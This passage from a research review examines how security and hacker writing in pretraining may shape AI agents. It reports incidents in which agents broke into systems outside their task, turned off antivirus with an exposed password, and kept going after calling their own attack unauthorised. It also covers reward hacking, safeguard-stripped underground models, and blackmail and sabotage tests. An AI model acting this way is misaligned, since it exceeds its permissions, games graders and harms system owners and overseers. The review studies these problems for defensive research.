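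But reward can only strengthen something that a model already does at least occasionally. Suppose that at the start of training an agent probes its surroundings once in every 1,000 attempts. In 100,000 attempts it will do so about 100 times, and each success can earn a reward. If it probes only once in a million attempts, it will most likely never do so in those 100,000, and there will be nothing to reward. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

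Hacker writing could raise that starting rate, and the later training would then turn a rare habit into a common one. OpenAI hasn't published the starting rate, and nobody has shown how it depends on the pretraining corpus. Even a rare action will eventually occur in a very long training run, so hacker writing might change only how soon the habit develops.

### Prompts and impossible tasks

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often agents working on ExploitGym break into systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents had the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. This is the largest effect measured in the three cases. The experiments changed the prompt and the software together, so they don't show which of them caused the drop.

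Because the pretraining corpus was the same in both conditions, this result limits how much the corpus alone can explain. It doesn't show where the model learned to break into systems. A prompt can make a model behave like a careful employee or a determined intruder only if the model has already learned something about how each behaves.

Impossible tasks also mattered. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Adjusting for the size of the two groups gives

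(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47,

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. The number of truly impossible tasks may be higher than 198. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30–40% can't be solved using the intended flaw. OpenAI's grader accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it, which might explain the difference.

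Irregular's jobs were similar in this respect. The backup agent had to download a file that the antivirus was meant to block, and the analyst needed a page that its account couldn't open. An honest agent would have had to report failure, which the prompts told the agents not to do.

An impossible task explains why an agent looks for another route, but not why it attacks instead of admitting defeat. OpenAI says that its agents rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task, and that they were more likely to use the message board the longer they worked. The agents also influenced each other. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack soon after it began. One of them reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

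### What pretraining could have contributed

Pretraining almost certainly supplied much of the agents' capability. An agent can't find a weakness in a wiki's source code unless it has learned how such software works and fails. Judging by the comparison of corpus sizes, most of this knowledge could have come from manuals, code and professional security writing.

It is harder to say whether pretraining also gave the agents a hacker's norms. The OpenAI agents often described the attack as unauthorised and then carried on. If hacker writing had taught them that getting past any barrier is acceptable, they would more likely have called the attack permitted. Their stated norms seem to have been mostly sound, but they tended to ignore them when a score was at stake.

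This doesn't rule out hacker writing as a cause, though. Many hackers have broken into systems knowing it was illegal, and a model trained on their accounts could learn to do the same.

Some of the agents' conduct does resemble the hacker culture found in Phrack and capture-the-flag write-ups. They shared discoveries freely, often with no benefit to their own task. One offered to credit another for its notes, and agents wrote things like "BOOM! It works." after successful break-ins. When the researchers classified the motives of 100 agents, they found what they call opportunistic exploration in 44.

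A simpler explanation for the sharing is that OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams through an official collaboration tool. OpenAI thinks this habit carried over to agents that had no such tool. The agents' excitement is weak evidence of influence from hacking culture, because programmers of all kinds write this way when something finally works.

Ordinary office habits are another possible source. People who can't open a file borrow a colleague's login, and people whose antivirus blocks an installation look up how to turn it off. Help forums and technical manuals contain a lot of this advice, mostly written for people working on their own machines. Irregular's backup agent similarly turned off the antivirus to complete a download, using an administrator's password that someone had left exposed. A hurried office worker might do this without any interest in hacking. The attack on the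 wiki looks more like a security researcher's work, because the analyst studied the source code to find a flaw.

None of the three investigations compared models with different pretraining, so none can separate these sources. Researchers have used other kinds of writing, such as stories about AI and posts from the forum 4chan, to test whether pretraining text can create dispositions. OpenAI evidently thinks it can. Its remedies include adding pretraining material about the risks of unauthorised access and improving its filters for machine-written text that could encourage bad behavior, but OpenAI doesn't mention removing anything that hackers wrote.

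### Attacker jargon in the agents' messages

The OpenAI agents used many attackers' terms in the messages they left for one another. "RCE" (remote code execution) meant running one's own commands on someone else's machine, "exfil" meant taking data out, and "c2" (command and control) meant the channel an intruder uses to direct machines they control. A reader could infer from these messages that the agents had absorbed the outlook of an underground forum along with its vocabulary.

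But defenders use the same words. Irregular uses "exfiltration" to describe what its agents did wrong, and OpenAI lists "exfiltration detection" among its new protections. A model could have learned these terms from government warnings, company reports, textbooks or news stories, many of which condemn the acts the terms describe. The agents were also likely to use such terms because their task in ExploitGym was to produce a working attack.

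The agents also picked up language from one another. One agent created a personal mailbox on the board and told the others how to use it, and within hours other agents were copying its format and naming style. Terms could spread the same way, so hundreds of agents may have picked up "swarm" from only a few early messages. Counting how often a term appears would therefore overstate the evidence that each agent had learned it in training.

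Other words on the board came from outside hacking culture. The agents assigned "owners" to pieces of work, asked for "consent" and issued "vetoes", which sound like project management terms. One agent told another to go ahead with a risky experiment only if it would accept "permadeath", a video game term for a character's permanent death. Vocabulary is therefore weak evidence of where the agents learned their norms, since the same reasoning would trace them to office managers and gamers as well as hackers.

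A security term can even help an agent recognise a limit. During the incident, one agent found that it could send email from a compromised account and considered asking a researcher for access to a dataset. It consulted the other agents first, and one vetoed the plan because the email would be "social engineering", the attackers' term for manipulating people into giving up access. The first agent then dropped the idea.

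## Models trained on dark-web and security text on purpose

Some developers have deliberately trained models on dark-web pages, security articles or hacking write-ups. Unlike the investigators of the 2026 incidents, they knew what text they had added and could compare the model before and after adding it. Most tested only what the model knew or could do, so their results are much better evidence about capability than about dispositions or norms.

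### DarkBERT and CyBERTuned

Jin, Jang and colleagues (2023) describe DarkBERT, a model for analysts who track crime on Tor. They started with RoBERTa, a small model trained on ordinary text, and continued its training on dark-web pages. Models of this type learn by filling in words hidden from a passage, and developers then train them to sort texts into categories. These models don't hold conversations or run commands.

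The team took starting addresses from public lists of Tor sites, followed the links, and saved the text of about 6.1 million English pages. They dropped very short pages, which were mostly error messages and login screens, and very long ones, which were mostly lists of keywords. A classifier sorted the remaining 5.4 million pages by subject, labelling 42% pornography and 15% hacking.

The team removed duplicates and deleted pages at random from the largest categories to stop one subject from dominating. The hacking category lost 93% of its text, more than any other. Hacking pages made up only about 4% of the finished 5.83-gigabyte corpus. DarkBERT therefore learned from much more text about drugs, finance and electronics than about hacking.

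The team also replaced email, web, IP and cryptocurrency addresses with placeholders, mainly to keep the model from learning private details. They did the same with any unbroken string of 38 or more characters, since most of these were file names, code fragments or hashes (long codes that identify a file).

They compared DarkBERT with RoBERTa and with BERT, an older model also trained on ordinary text. The table shows F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model flags.

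| Task | DarkBERT | RoBERTa | Best version of BERT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sort dark-web pages by subject (CoDA dataset) | 94.3 | 93.3 | 92.8 |
| Sort dark-web pages by subject (DUTA dataset) | 80.0 | 78.6 | 78.2 |
| Recognise ransomware leak sites | 84.1 | 44.3 | 70.8 |
| Recognise noteworthy forum threads | 54.2 | 18.7 | 28.8 |

Dark-web training barely helped with sorting pages by subject, which the ordinary models already did well. It helped much more with leak sites, where ransomware gangs publish stolen data to pressure their victims, and with threads from the hacking forum RaidForums. BERT is probably a fairer comparison than RoBERTa on these two tasks. Both learned from ordinary text, so a lack of dark-web text can't fully explain RoBERTa's very low scores.

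The tests were small. The leak-site test used 105 leak-site pages and 679 others. For the forum test, two analysts marked 249 of 1,873 threads as noteworthy, such as ones that shared a company's confidential data. DarkBERT found only 45% of these.

All these tests measure how well DarkBERT recognises criminal writing. They can't show how an agent trained on the same pages would act, because DarkBERT never chooses an action. A cautious agent would also need to recognise criminal writing.

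Some of the same researchers later examined the use of placeholders in *Ignore Me But Don't Replace Me* (Jang, Cui and colleagues, 2024), which introduced CyBERTuned, another fill-in-the-word model. The team collected security articles, paper abstracts, Wikipedia pages and official descriptions of software flaws, and they list no underground forums among their sources. They trained the model on 34,000 articles from sites aimed at experts.

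Web addresses were about 40 times as common in these articles as in C4, the general web corpus. When the team replaced every address and hash with a placeholder, the model became worse at predicting missing words near hashes, IP addresses and similar codes. It worked better to leave them in the text but not train the model to predict the random ones. With this method, the model beat RoBERTa by 2 to 4 points on three tasks, including finding the names of malware in a report. These tasks, too, measured only how well the model understood text.

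### Security text in larger models

Models that can write answers or act as agents are usually much larger. Developers can add knowledge to such a model by continuing its pretraining on new text. In 2025, Cisco and Trend Micro each did this with a version of Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model.

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam et al., 2025) describes Cisco's model, Foundation-Sec-8B. The team's crawler started from security websites and followed links only from pages that passed a relevance test. Other programs copied known security sites that are harder to crawl. The team collected more than 4 tebibytes of raw data and cut it to 5.1 billion tokens. They chose not to use FineWeb because its English-language filter rejects useful descriptions of software flaws, which often contain a lot of code and abbreviations. They gave extra weight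 to text about attackers' tactics and techniques.

Kassianik and colleagues name no underground forums among their sources, but they don't give a full list, so the corpus might contain some forum text.

Trend Micro's *Primus* corpus includes notes that the company's experts contributed, based on public sources, underground forums and decoy computers that record attacks. Most of the notes are short, and those filed as reports average 83 tokens. Excluding entries on software vulnerabilities, which probably come mostly from public databases, the notes contain about 2.4 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the corpus's 2.8 billion. Only part of that text came from forums. The notes seem to be analysts' summaries, so they probably preserve little of how forum members write.

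Trend Micro reports that training on the whole corpus improved its combined security score by 15.88%, from 2.29 to 2.66. The percentage makes the improvement sound larger than it was. The combined score is the sum of six test scores minus the average error on a seventh test, in which the model rates how severe a flaw is. Half of the rise came from smaller errors on the severity test, and the other six scores rose by 0.4 to 8.7 percentage points.

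RedSage, from January 2026, is a successor to both models. Suryanto and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B, a general model from Alibaba. They trained it on 11.7 billion tokens, mostly security text from FineWeb, and then on about 850 million tokens from sources they chose, including the hacking tutorials and capture-the-flag write-ups mentioned earlier.

All three teams used some of the same tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the additional pretraining.

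| Test | Foundation-Sec-8B | Primus | RedSage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Match a reported flaw to its underlying type of weakness | 63.0 → 72.0 | 59.1 → 67.8 | 63.5 → 78.4 |
| Questions on threat intelligence | 62.3 → 66.2 | 64.2 → 66.8 | 68.8 → 71.0 |
| General security questions (CyberMetric) | 84.8 → 84.8 | 85.6 → 86.6 | 92.0 → 92.6 |

The models improved most at matching flaws to types of weakness, which requires knowing a standard catalogue that defenders use. They improved very little on general security questions. Foundation-Sec-8B also lost 2.4 points on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

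RedSage also gives some idea of what offensive writing adds. Suryanto and colleagues trained one version only on a sorted collection of 150 million tokens, about a quarter of which covers offensive skills. Its accuracy rose from 88.2% to 88.8% on questions about offensive skills and from 81.9% to 84.6% on questions about security frameworks. The team had generated these questions from the same collection, which should have favoured the trained model. The base model, Qwen3-8B, had already been pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, so it probably knew most of the offensive material. However, multiple-choice questions can miss improvements in practical skill.

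Qwen3-8B, with no extra security training, averaged 80.8% across nine sets of security questions, compared with 76.9% for Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, which was trained on 5 billion tokens of security text. Starting from a better general model made more difference than the security text.

### Agents trained on capture-the-flag write-ups

A model can answer questions about hacking without being able to hack. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites a large benchmark, CAIBench, on which models' security knowledge did not translate into being able to attack or defend systems. Agents trained with the help of capture-the-flag write-ups therefore give better evidence of practical skill.

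*Cyber-Zero* (2025) made training material for agents from 6,188 public write-ups on 4,610 puzzles set in contests between 2017 and 2025. It left out write-ups from the contests used in its tests, so that agents couldn't simply memorise the answers. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) warns that training and test puzzles can overlap, and calls for standard rules to keep them apart.

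*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) trained agents on 486 successful attempts at contest puzzles, after removing all write-up text from them. This improved the agents' results by up to 11.6 percentage points. The result is good evidence that practice on contest puzzles improves an agent's hacking ability, but weaker evidence about the effect of write-ups, which could only have influenced the agents indirectly.

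The same material could have a much smaller effect in an ordinary pretraining corpus. These developers trained agents on complete solutions, command by command, whereas a pretraining corpus contains a few write-ups among trillions of other tokens.

The reported improvement is in capability, but the method could also affect disposition. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* points out that CTF-Dojo keeps any attempt that produces the correct flag, without checking how the agent got it. Training on these attempts could reinforce reward hacking. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had the same weakness.

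### Models sold to criminals

Sellers on criminal forums and Telegram have offered models such as WormGPT, FraudGPT and EvilGPT, which they advertise as unrestricted or specially trained for malicious use. A model really trained on criminals' writing would be useful evidence of how that writing affects a model's behavior.

The security company Forescout investigated such models between February and April 2025 and found that many were ordinary commercial models under another name. One WormGPT ran on xAI's Grok, and two others ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. A bot called DarkGPT ran on Google's Gemini. The seller of another WormGPT showed Forescout a sample answer whose style suggested a repackaged Claude or Gemini. Some sellers might have trained their models further, but Forescout reports no evidence that any used a special collection of hacker text.

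Some of these supposedly unrestricted models refused requests. One DarkGPT bot would not help write an exploit, a refusal Forescout attributes to the commercial model behind it. The WormGPT based on GPT-4o also refused once. Both bots seem to have kept some of the safety training of the commercial models they ran on.

Forescout compared these underground models with open and commercial ones on four tasks. The models had to find a flaw in a short program in two of the tasks and write a working exploit in the other two.

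- None of the 16 open models gave a fully correct answer to any task.
- Forescout found 23 underground models but could fully test only 11. Nine of these found the first flaw and six wrote the easier exploit, but none wrote the harder one.
- Three of the 17 commercial models wrote the harder exploit.

The underground models probably beat the open ones because many ran on strong commercial models, while the open models were compressed and had lost some accuracy, so these results don't show that underground training helps. Forescout also didn't pay for premium versions of the underground models, which might have done better.

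The results were very different when Forescout repeated the tests in 2026 with eight general-purpose models running as agents. All eight found both flaws, and four wrote the easier exploit. Two of those four, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the open model Kimi K2.5, also wrote the harder one. Newer models have since overtaken both.

Forescout tested no new underground models in 2026 because it found no convincing candidates. Advertisements for them had nearly disappeared from the forums. When people asked for WormGPT, other members often told them that such projects were dead and recommended commercial or open models. The coding version of Xanthorox, one service still on sale, cost $8,000 a year. Its seller admitted that expecting better results than the leading AI companies achieve was unrealistic, and earlier research had suggested that Xanthorox was Gemini with its safeguards bypassed.

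Criminals' own skill also affects what they can do with AI. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* studied files left behind by attackers and found that novices could make malicious tools with AI but had limited success, while experts could build sophisticated ones.

If training on underground text gave models a large advantage, criminals would have good reason to pay for it. Most now seem to prefer general models, but this is only weak evidence that such training has little effect, because the sellers may never have tried it.

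### Tests of safety and refusal

Only a few of these projects tested anything close to disposition. Kassianik and colleagues left out CyberSecEval 3, a benchmark that covers resistance to manipulation and autonomous attacks, because they wanted to measure knowledge. Suryanto and colleagues warn that RedSage could be misused, but their reported results cover knowledge, skills and general ability.

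The Primus team tested their model's safety with Garak, a toolkit that checks whether a model's safeguards can be bypassed and whether it leaks data or produces toxic text. They found no significant difference from the original Llama. But the version they tested was a three-to-one blend of their trained model and the original, and the blending may have restored some of Llama's earlier behavior.

*CyberLLMInstruct* (2025), by contrast, found that models became less safe after post-training on security instructions, including realistic malicious ones. The models became more likely to reveal sensitive information and to follow instructions hidden in the text they were given. They also did well on security questions, scoring up to 92.5% on CyberMetric.

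The malicious content may not have caused this loss of safety. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that post-training on ordinary, harmless instructions could also weaken the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2.

WhiteRabbitNeo is an open model built for offensive security work, without safeguards. When Kassianik and colleagues tested it, its scores on security questions were within one percentage point of those of the Llama model it was based on, so its training seems to have added little of the knowledge they measured. The training might still have made the model much more willing to help with an attack, but measuring that requires a separate test, which they didn't run.

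Willingness can also change between versions of a company's models. An OpenAI model wrote both exploits for Forescout in 2025, after some persuasion, but a newer one refused both tasks in 2026. Forescout attributes the refusals to a change in OpenAI's safety policies, and there is no sign that hacker text played a role.

Even these tests measure only how a model responds when someone asks for something harmful or tries to trick it. A model that refuses to write an exploit on request might still attack a system that blocks an ordinary task. To test this, researchers could give RedSage and the original Qwen3-8B the same post-training and compare them on office tasks like Irregular's.

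## Pretraining experiments on AI stories and 4chan posts

Two research teams have varied pretraining text and measured how the resulting models tend to behave, rather than what they know. One team used stories about AI, and the other used posts from the forum 4chan. Neither used hacker writing, so their results apply to it only by analogy, but they are some of the best controlled evidence on whether a model picks up dispositions from pretraining text.

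### Stories about AI

A lot of writing about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes machines that deceive or overpower people. A language model learns from this writing how an AI usually behaves, and its developers then tell it that it is an AI, so it might behave like those machines. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned model acts against the intentions of the people in charge, for example by lying to them or resisting shutdown.

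Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Every model received about 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining. The models differed in what their training text contained about AI:

- The unfiltered model learned from ordinary web text.
- For the filtered model, the team removed documents that matched a long list of AI-related terms. This took out 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeats of other documents.
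- The bad-story model learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% of added documents in which an AI chooses a misaligned action.
- The good-story model learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% of added documents in which an AI faces the same kind of choice and behaves well.

Other language models wrote the added "stories," which include imitation news articles, research papers and textbook chapters as well as fiction.

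The team then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts about AI safety. The added documents covered the situations in these questions, with nearly 3,000 of each kind per question. The other 1,503 came from a textbook. The team wrote no documents for them, so they test whether what the models learned carries over to new situations.

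The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last two columns give the results after post-training, with a prompt telling the model that it is a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Model | Raw, article questions | Raw, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
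| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad stories added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Good stories added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Among the raw models, the good stories had by far the largest effect, and it carried over fully to the textbook questions. The bad stories added only six percentage points on the article questions and nothing on the textbook ones.

The unfiltered model's 45% is hard to interpret, because a model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time. Tice and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders and found that the unfiltered model was the most likely to favour an option because of its position, so its score may partly reflect a poor grasp of the questions. The bad stories had a much clearer effect when the team added them late. A model that saw them only during midtraining chose the misaligned action 67% of the time, and one that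 saw them only in a final billion tokens of training chose it 73.5% of the time.

The filtered model's improvement is also hard to attribute to the loss of bad examples, because the filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, good and bad. For instance, it removed any document that mentioned large language models or OpenAI.

The team trained each model only once, at about $35,000 per model, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance between runs.

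### What survived post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training. They were first trained on about 2.15 million example conversations, then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

The good-story model still chose the misaligned action only 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. It also kept this advantage through a further 700 million tokens of ordinary training on Python and multiple-choice questions. But models trained on the good stories scored 2 to 4 points lower on average on general tests. The stories also did not consistently protect the models when the researchers later trained them on narrowly harmful advice.

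Most surprisingly, the bad-story model had the worst score of the four before post-training but did better than both the unfiltered and the filtered models afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that including many examples of bad behavior early in training may make that behavior easier to target in post-training.

The two models that got the bad stories only near the end of training didn't show this benefit. After post-training, they still chose the misaligned action 42% and 43% of the time, more often than the unfiltered model. They also got only about a tenth as many of these documents, so either the timing or the smaller amount could explain the difference.

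### 4chan posts

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen et al., 2025) had already found something similar with abusive language. Developers often remove toxic text from a corpus so that a model won't imitate it. But Li and colleagues suspected that a model that has rarely seen abuse may form only a vague internal representation of it, which would be hard to suppress in post-training.

Inside a model, the text it is processing becomes long lists of numbers, and many concepts correspond roughly to directions in the space of those numbers. A model usually has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap, and pushing the model away from one concept disturbs others. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as

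max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

where vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length one. A value of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means that it lies on the same line as another one.

They first tried this in a tiny model that had to fit 12 concepts into 4 dimensions. Some overlap was unavoidable, because geometry requires the largest value to be at least

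√((12 − 4) / ((12 − 1) × 4)) ≈ 0.43.

A typical concept had an entanglement of about 0.8. Concepts that were rare in the training data had higher entanglement, which fell towards 0.8 as the researchers added more examples.

They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Each version received the same set of about 20 billion tokens from C4, the filtered web corpus described earlier. The researchers added posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board in steps of 5%, from 0% to 25%, and trained each version twice.

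Probes are simple classifiers, trained here to distinguish toxic text from harmless text using the activity of one small part of the model. On average, they were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model pretrained on 25% 4chan text than in the one pretrained on clean data. But the 4chan model also had more parts where the probes were especially accurate, and those parts are the most useful for changing its behavior.

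Steering shifts the activity in the chosen parts away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The researchers compared it with a prompt asking for respectful answers, post-training on example answers, and DPO. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two tests, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts (RTP), for the clean model and the model trained with 10% 4chan text.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, clean | RTP, 10% 4chan |
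|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. After any of the treatments, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment, though the difference was only about two points after training on example answers.

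Steering worked best on the model trained with 10% 4chan text. With more 4chan text, the steered models became more toxic again, though they were still less toxic than the steered clean model. DPO gave a similar curve on ToxiGen, with scores of 38.9, 33.9, 27.5, 26.9 and 29.3 at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20% 4chan text. Li and colleagues warn that the best percentage probably depends on the size of the model and its corpus.

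Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the 4chan model. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under medium steering with the clean model under strong steering, because the two were then about equally good at prediction. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RTP (14.3 against 13.3). The 4chan model's advantage is therefore solid under weak steering and less certain under stronger steering.

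The 4chan text also gave no protection by itself. Before any treatment, attacks using prompts designed to produce harmful answers succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the 4chan model. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%.

### Why the two results are compatible

Tice and colleagues and Li and colleagues both found that bad text made the base model worse, and both found cases where it made the unwanted trait easier to reduce afterwards. This helps reconcile their seemingly opposite conclusions, with Tice's team reporting that bad text makes a model worse and Li's that it makes a model better. In Tice's experiments, post-training cut the rate of misaligned choices by 30 points, from 51% to 21%, in the model trained on bad-AI stories, and by 11 points in the unfiltered model. In Li's, DPO cut toxicity on ToxiGen by 22 points in the model trained with 10% 4chan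 text, and by less than 3 points in the model trained without it.

A model's final disposition therefore depends on where it starts and how easily later training can change it. Bad text can give the model a worse starting point but also make it easier to change, so the overall effect could be good or bad.

Studies that look only at raw models will tend to favour removing toxic data. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) deleted the toxic sentences from a small corpus (3.39% of its sentences), and models trained on the rest showed significantly less bias. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences did not reduce bias as much. The paper measured bias during pretraining, so its result agrees with what Li and colleagues found before treatment but doesn't test whether the bias would have been easier to remove later.

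The explanation based on clearer internal representations fits the 4chan experiment better than the AI-story experiment. In the 4chan experiment, Li and colleagues examined their models' internals and then used treatments aimed at toxicity. The safety examples in Tice and colleagues' post-training mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests and had little to do with deception or power-seeking by an AI, so it is unclear why they would help the bad-story model in particular.

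Both explanations also assume that later training discourages the bad behavior. If it encourages the behavior instead, familiarity from pretraining could make the model behave worse. In the toy models of *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), the effects of later bad training on difficult tasks spread further when pretraining included more bad examples.

This matters for hacker writing because a model that has seen many accounts of break-ins might have a clearer idea of what it means to cross a security boundary, and post-training could use that idea to teach it not to cross one. But if the model were rewarded for getting past barriers, as OpenAI's agents were, the same familiarity could help it learn to break in.

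### Documents that approve of cheating

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested a case where later training did reward the bad behavior. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix flaws. They hoped that if the model regarded cheating as harmless, learning to cheat on tasks would not lead it to misbehave in other ways too, which is a known problem.

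The documents seemed to work at first. The model gave favorable answers about reward hacking, even when challenged, and about its own cheating. Jose and Stastny then trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating, and gave it hints about how to cheat.

The model trained on the documents learned to cheat faster and more reliably than the original. Nearly every run was cheating after 10 to 15 of the 24 training steps. The model also became more misaligned in other situations, such as one where it could frame a colleague for a crime. Its runs ended with combined misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs that cheated without the documents. Putting the same message in the prompt during the reward training worked much better. Those models still cheated but scored about as low on misalignment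 as models that never learned to cheat.

In another experiment, Jose and Stastny wrote documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views. Models trained on these documents and then rewarded for cheating did adopt those views. The researchers conclude that documents can create a new association fairly predictably but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

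This experiment is the closest here to the question about hacker writing, because its documents praised finding and using loopholes. It supports the idea that such text can make a model develop a habit of exploiting systems sooner once later training rewards it. But the documents both described and approved of the methods, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of attitude. They also repeated one message thousands of times, which ordinary hacker writing doesn't do.

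### How far good examples carry over

In Tice and colleagues' experiments, adding 1% of good stories about AI reduced misalignment more than removing 9% of the data. Removing other text about AI helped little once the good stories were added. The post-trained model chose the misaligned action 7% of the time with both changes and 9% with the good stories alone. If this holds for real agents, developers who worry about hacker writing could leave it in the training data and add examples of agents that respect limits.

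OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) gives a reason for doubt. OpenAI took a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini, and trained two copies on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, one on the good documents and the other on the bad. A third copy was trained on neither. OpenAI then trained all three by rewarding correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and gave them no safety training.

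The three models ranked as expected on Tice and colleagues' own questions, though the differences were smaller. On most tests of ordinary conversation, the good-story and bad-story models scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model with no stories. The three models' average scores on agent tests did not differ significantly. Some of the agent tests used coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, similar to the impossible tasks in the Hugging Face incident.

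On one conversation test, the bad stories led to better behavior than the good ones. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of story make AI misbehavior a more prominent subject for the model, which could help it learn good behavior from later rewards. OpenAI links this idea to the 4chan experiment but has not tested it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, studies tests in which a Claude model acts as an agent in a fictional company and can reach its goal through blackmail or sabotage. At the time of Claude 4, safety training consisted mostly of conversations without tools. The researchers think this training didn't cover the situations in the tests, so the model fell back on what its pretraining text had taught it to expect from an AI. In one test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

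They then trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. In the best case, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the improvements from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Other experiments showed that examples work better when they include reasons. One model was trained on thousands of cases similar to the test, in which an AI simply avoided the bad action. Its rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient examples showed Claude giving careful advice to people with ethical dilemmas, rather than acting as an agent. Only 3 million tokens of these lowered the rate to about 1%.

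Several things could explain why OpenAI's and Anthropic's results differ. Anthropic wrote about a specific character and explained its reasons, then gave the model post-training that fitted the character. OpenAI used another team's documents and deliberately left out safety training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that documents can change what a model learns from later training. They trained two models on documents about different rules of conduct, then gave both identical post-training, and the models adopted different values.

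Good behavior can also carry over between subjects during post-training. In a separate study, OpenAI rewarded a model for good behavior only in conversations about health, and the model then did less reward hacking and was less deceptive elsewhere.

None of this guarantees that a model will apply what it learned in training when it works as a security agent and runs into an access restriction. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to prevent reward hacking in tasks that reward it, and reward hacking was a large part of the problem in the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic has some of the best results but doesn't consider the problem solved. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the company increasingly needs to look inside its models to understand misaligned behavior and to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.

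### Adding context or rewriting the text

Developers could also keep a harmful document and add a comment to it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) added comments to about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus, choosing equal amounts of harmful and harmless text. The researchers inserted a first-person comment, averaging 53 tokens, at a random point in each chosen document to judge the preceding text by a written set of values. They trained 3-billion-parameter models with the comments throughout pretraining, with the comments only at the end, with no comments, and with the harmful documents removed.

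In moral dilemmas involving AI, the model trained with comments throughout chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the model trained with none. Neither removing the harmful documents nor adding the comments only at the end produced such an improvement. However, late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resisting attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

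The advantage of early comments over late ones seems to conflict with the AI stories experiment, where good stories in the last billion tokens gave the same 9% after post-training as good stories throughout. The two teams used different kinds of text and different tests, so timing may matter more for some lessons than for others. The effect of timing may also depend on scale, since early comments beat late ones on the dilemmas by only about 4 points in a smaller version of Minder and colleagues' experiment, compared with 19 in the larger one.

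Third-person comments did little to help the models follow the written values, and comments on harmful documents alone worked less well than comments on both harmful and harmless ones. The improvement in the dilemmas also depended on post-training with the same style of comment. Following a hacking tutorial with a security company's warning might therefore improve a model's behavior less than its developers hope.

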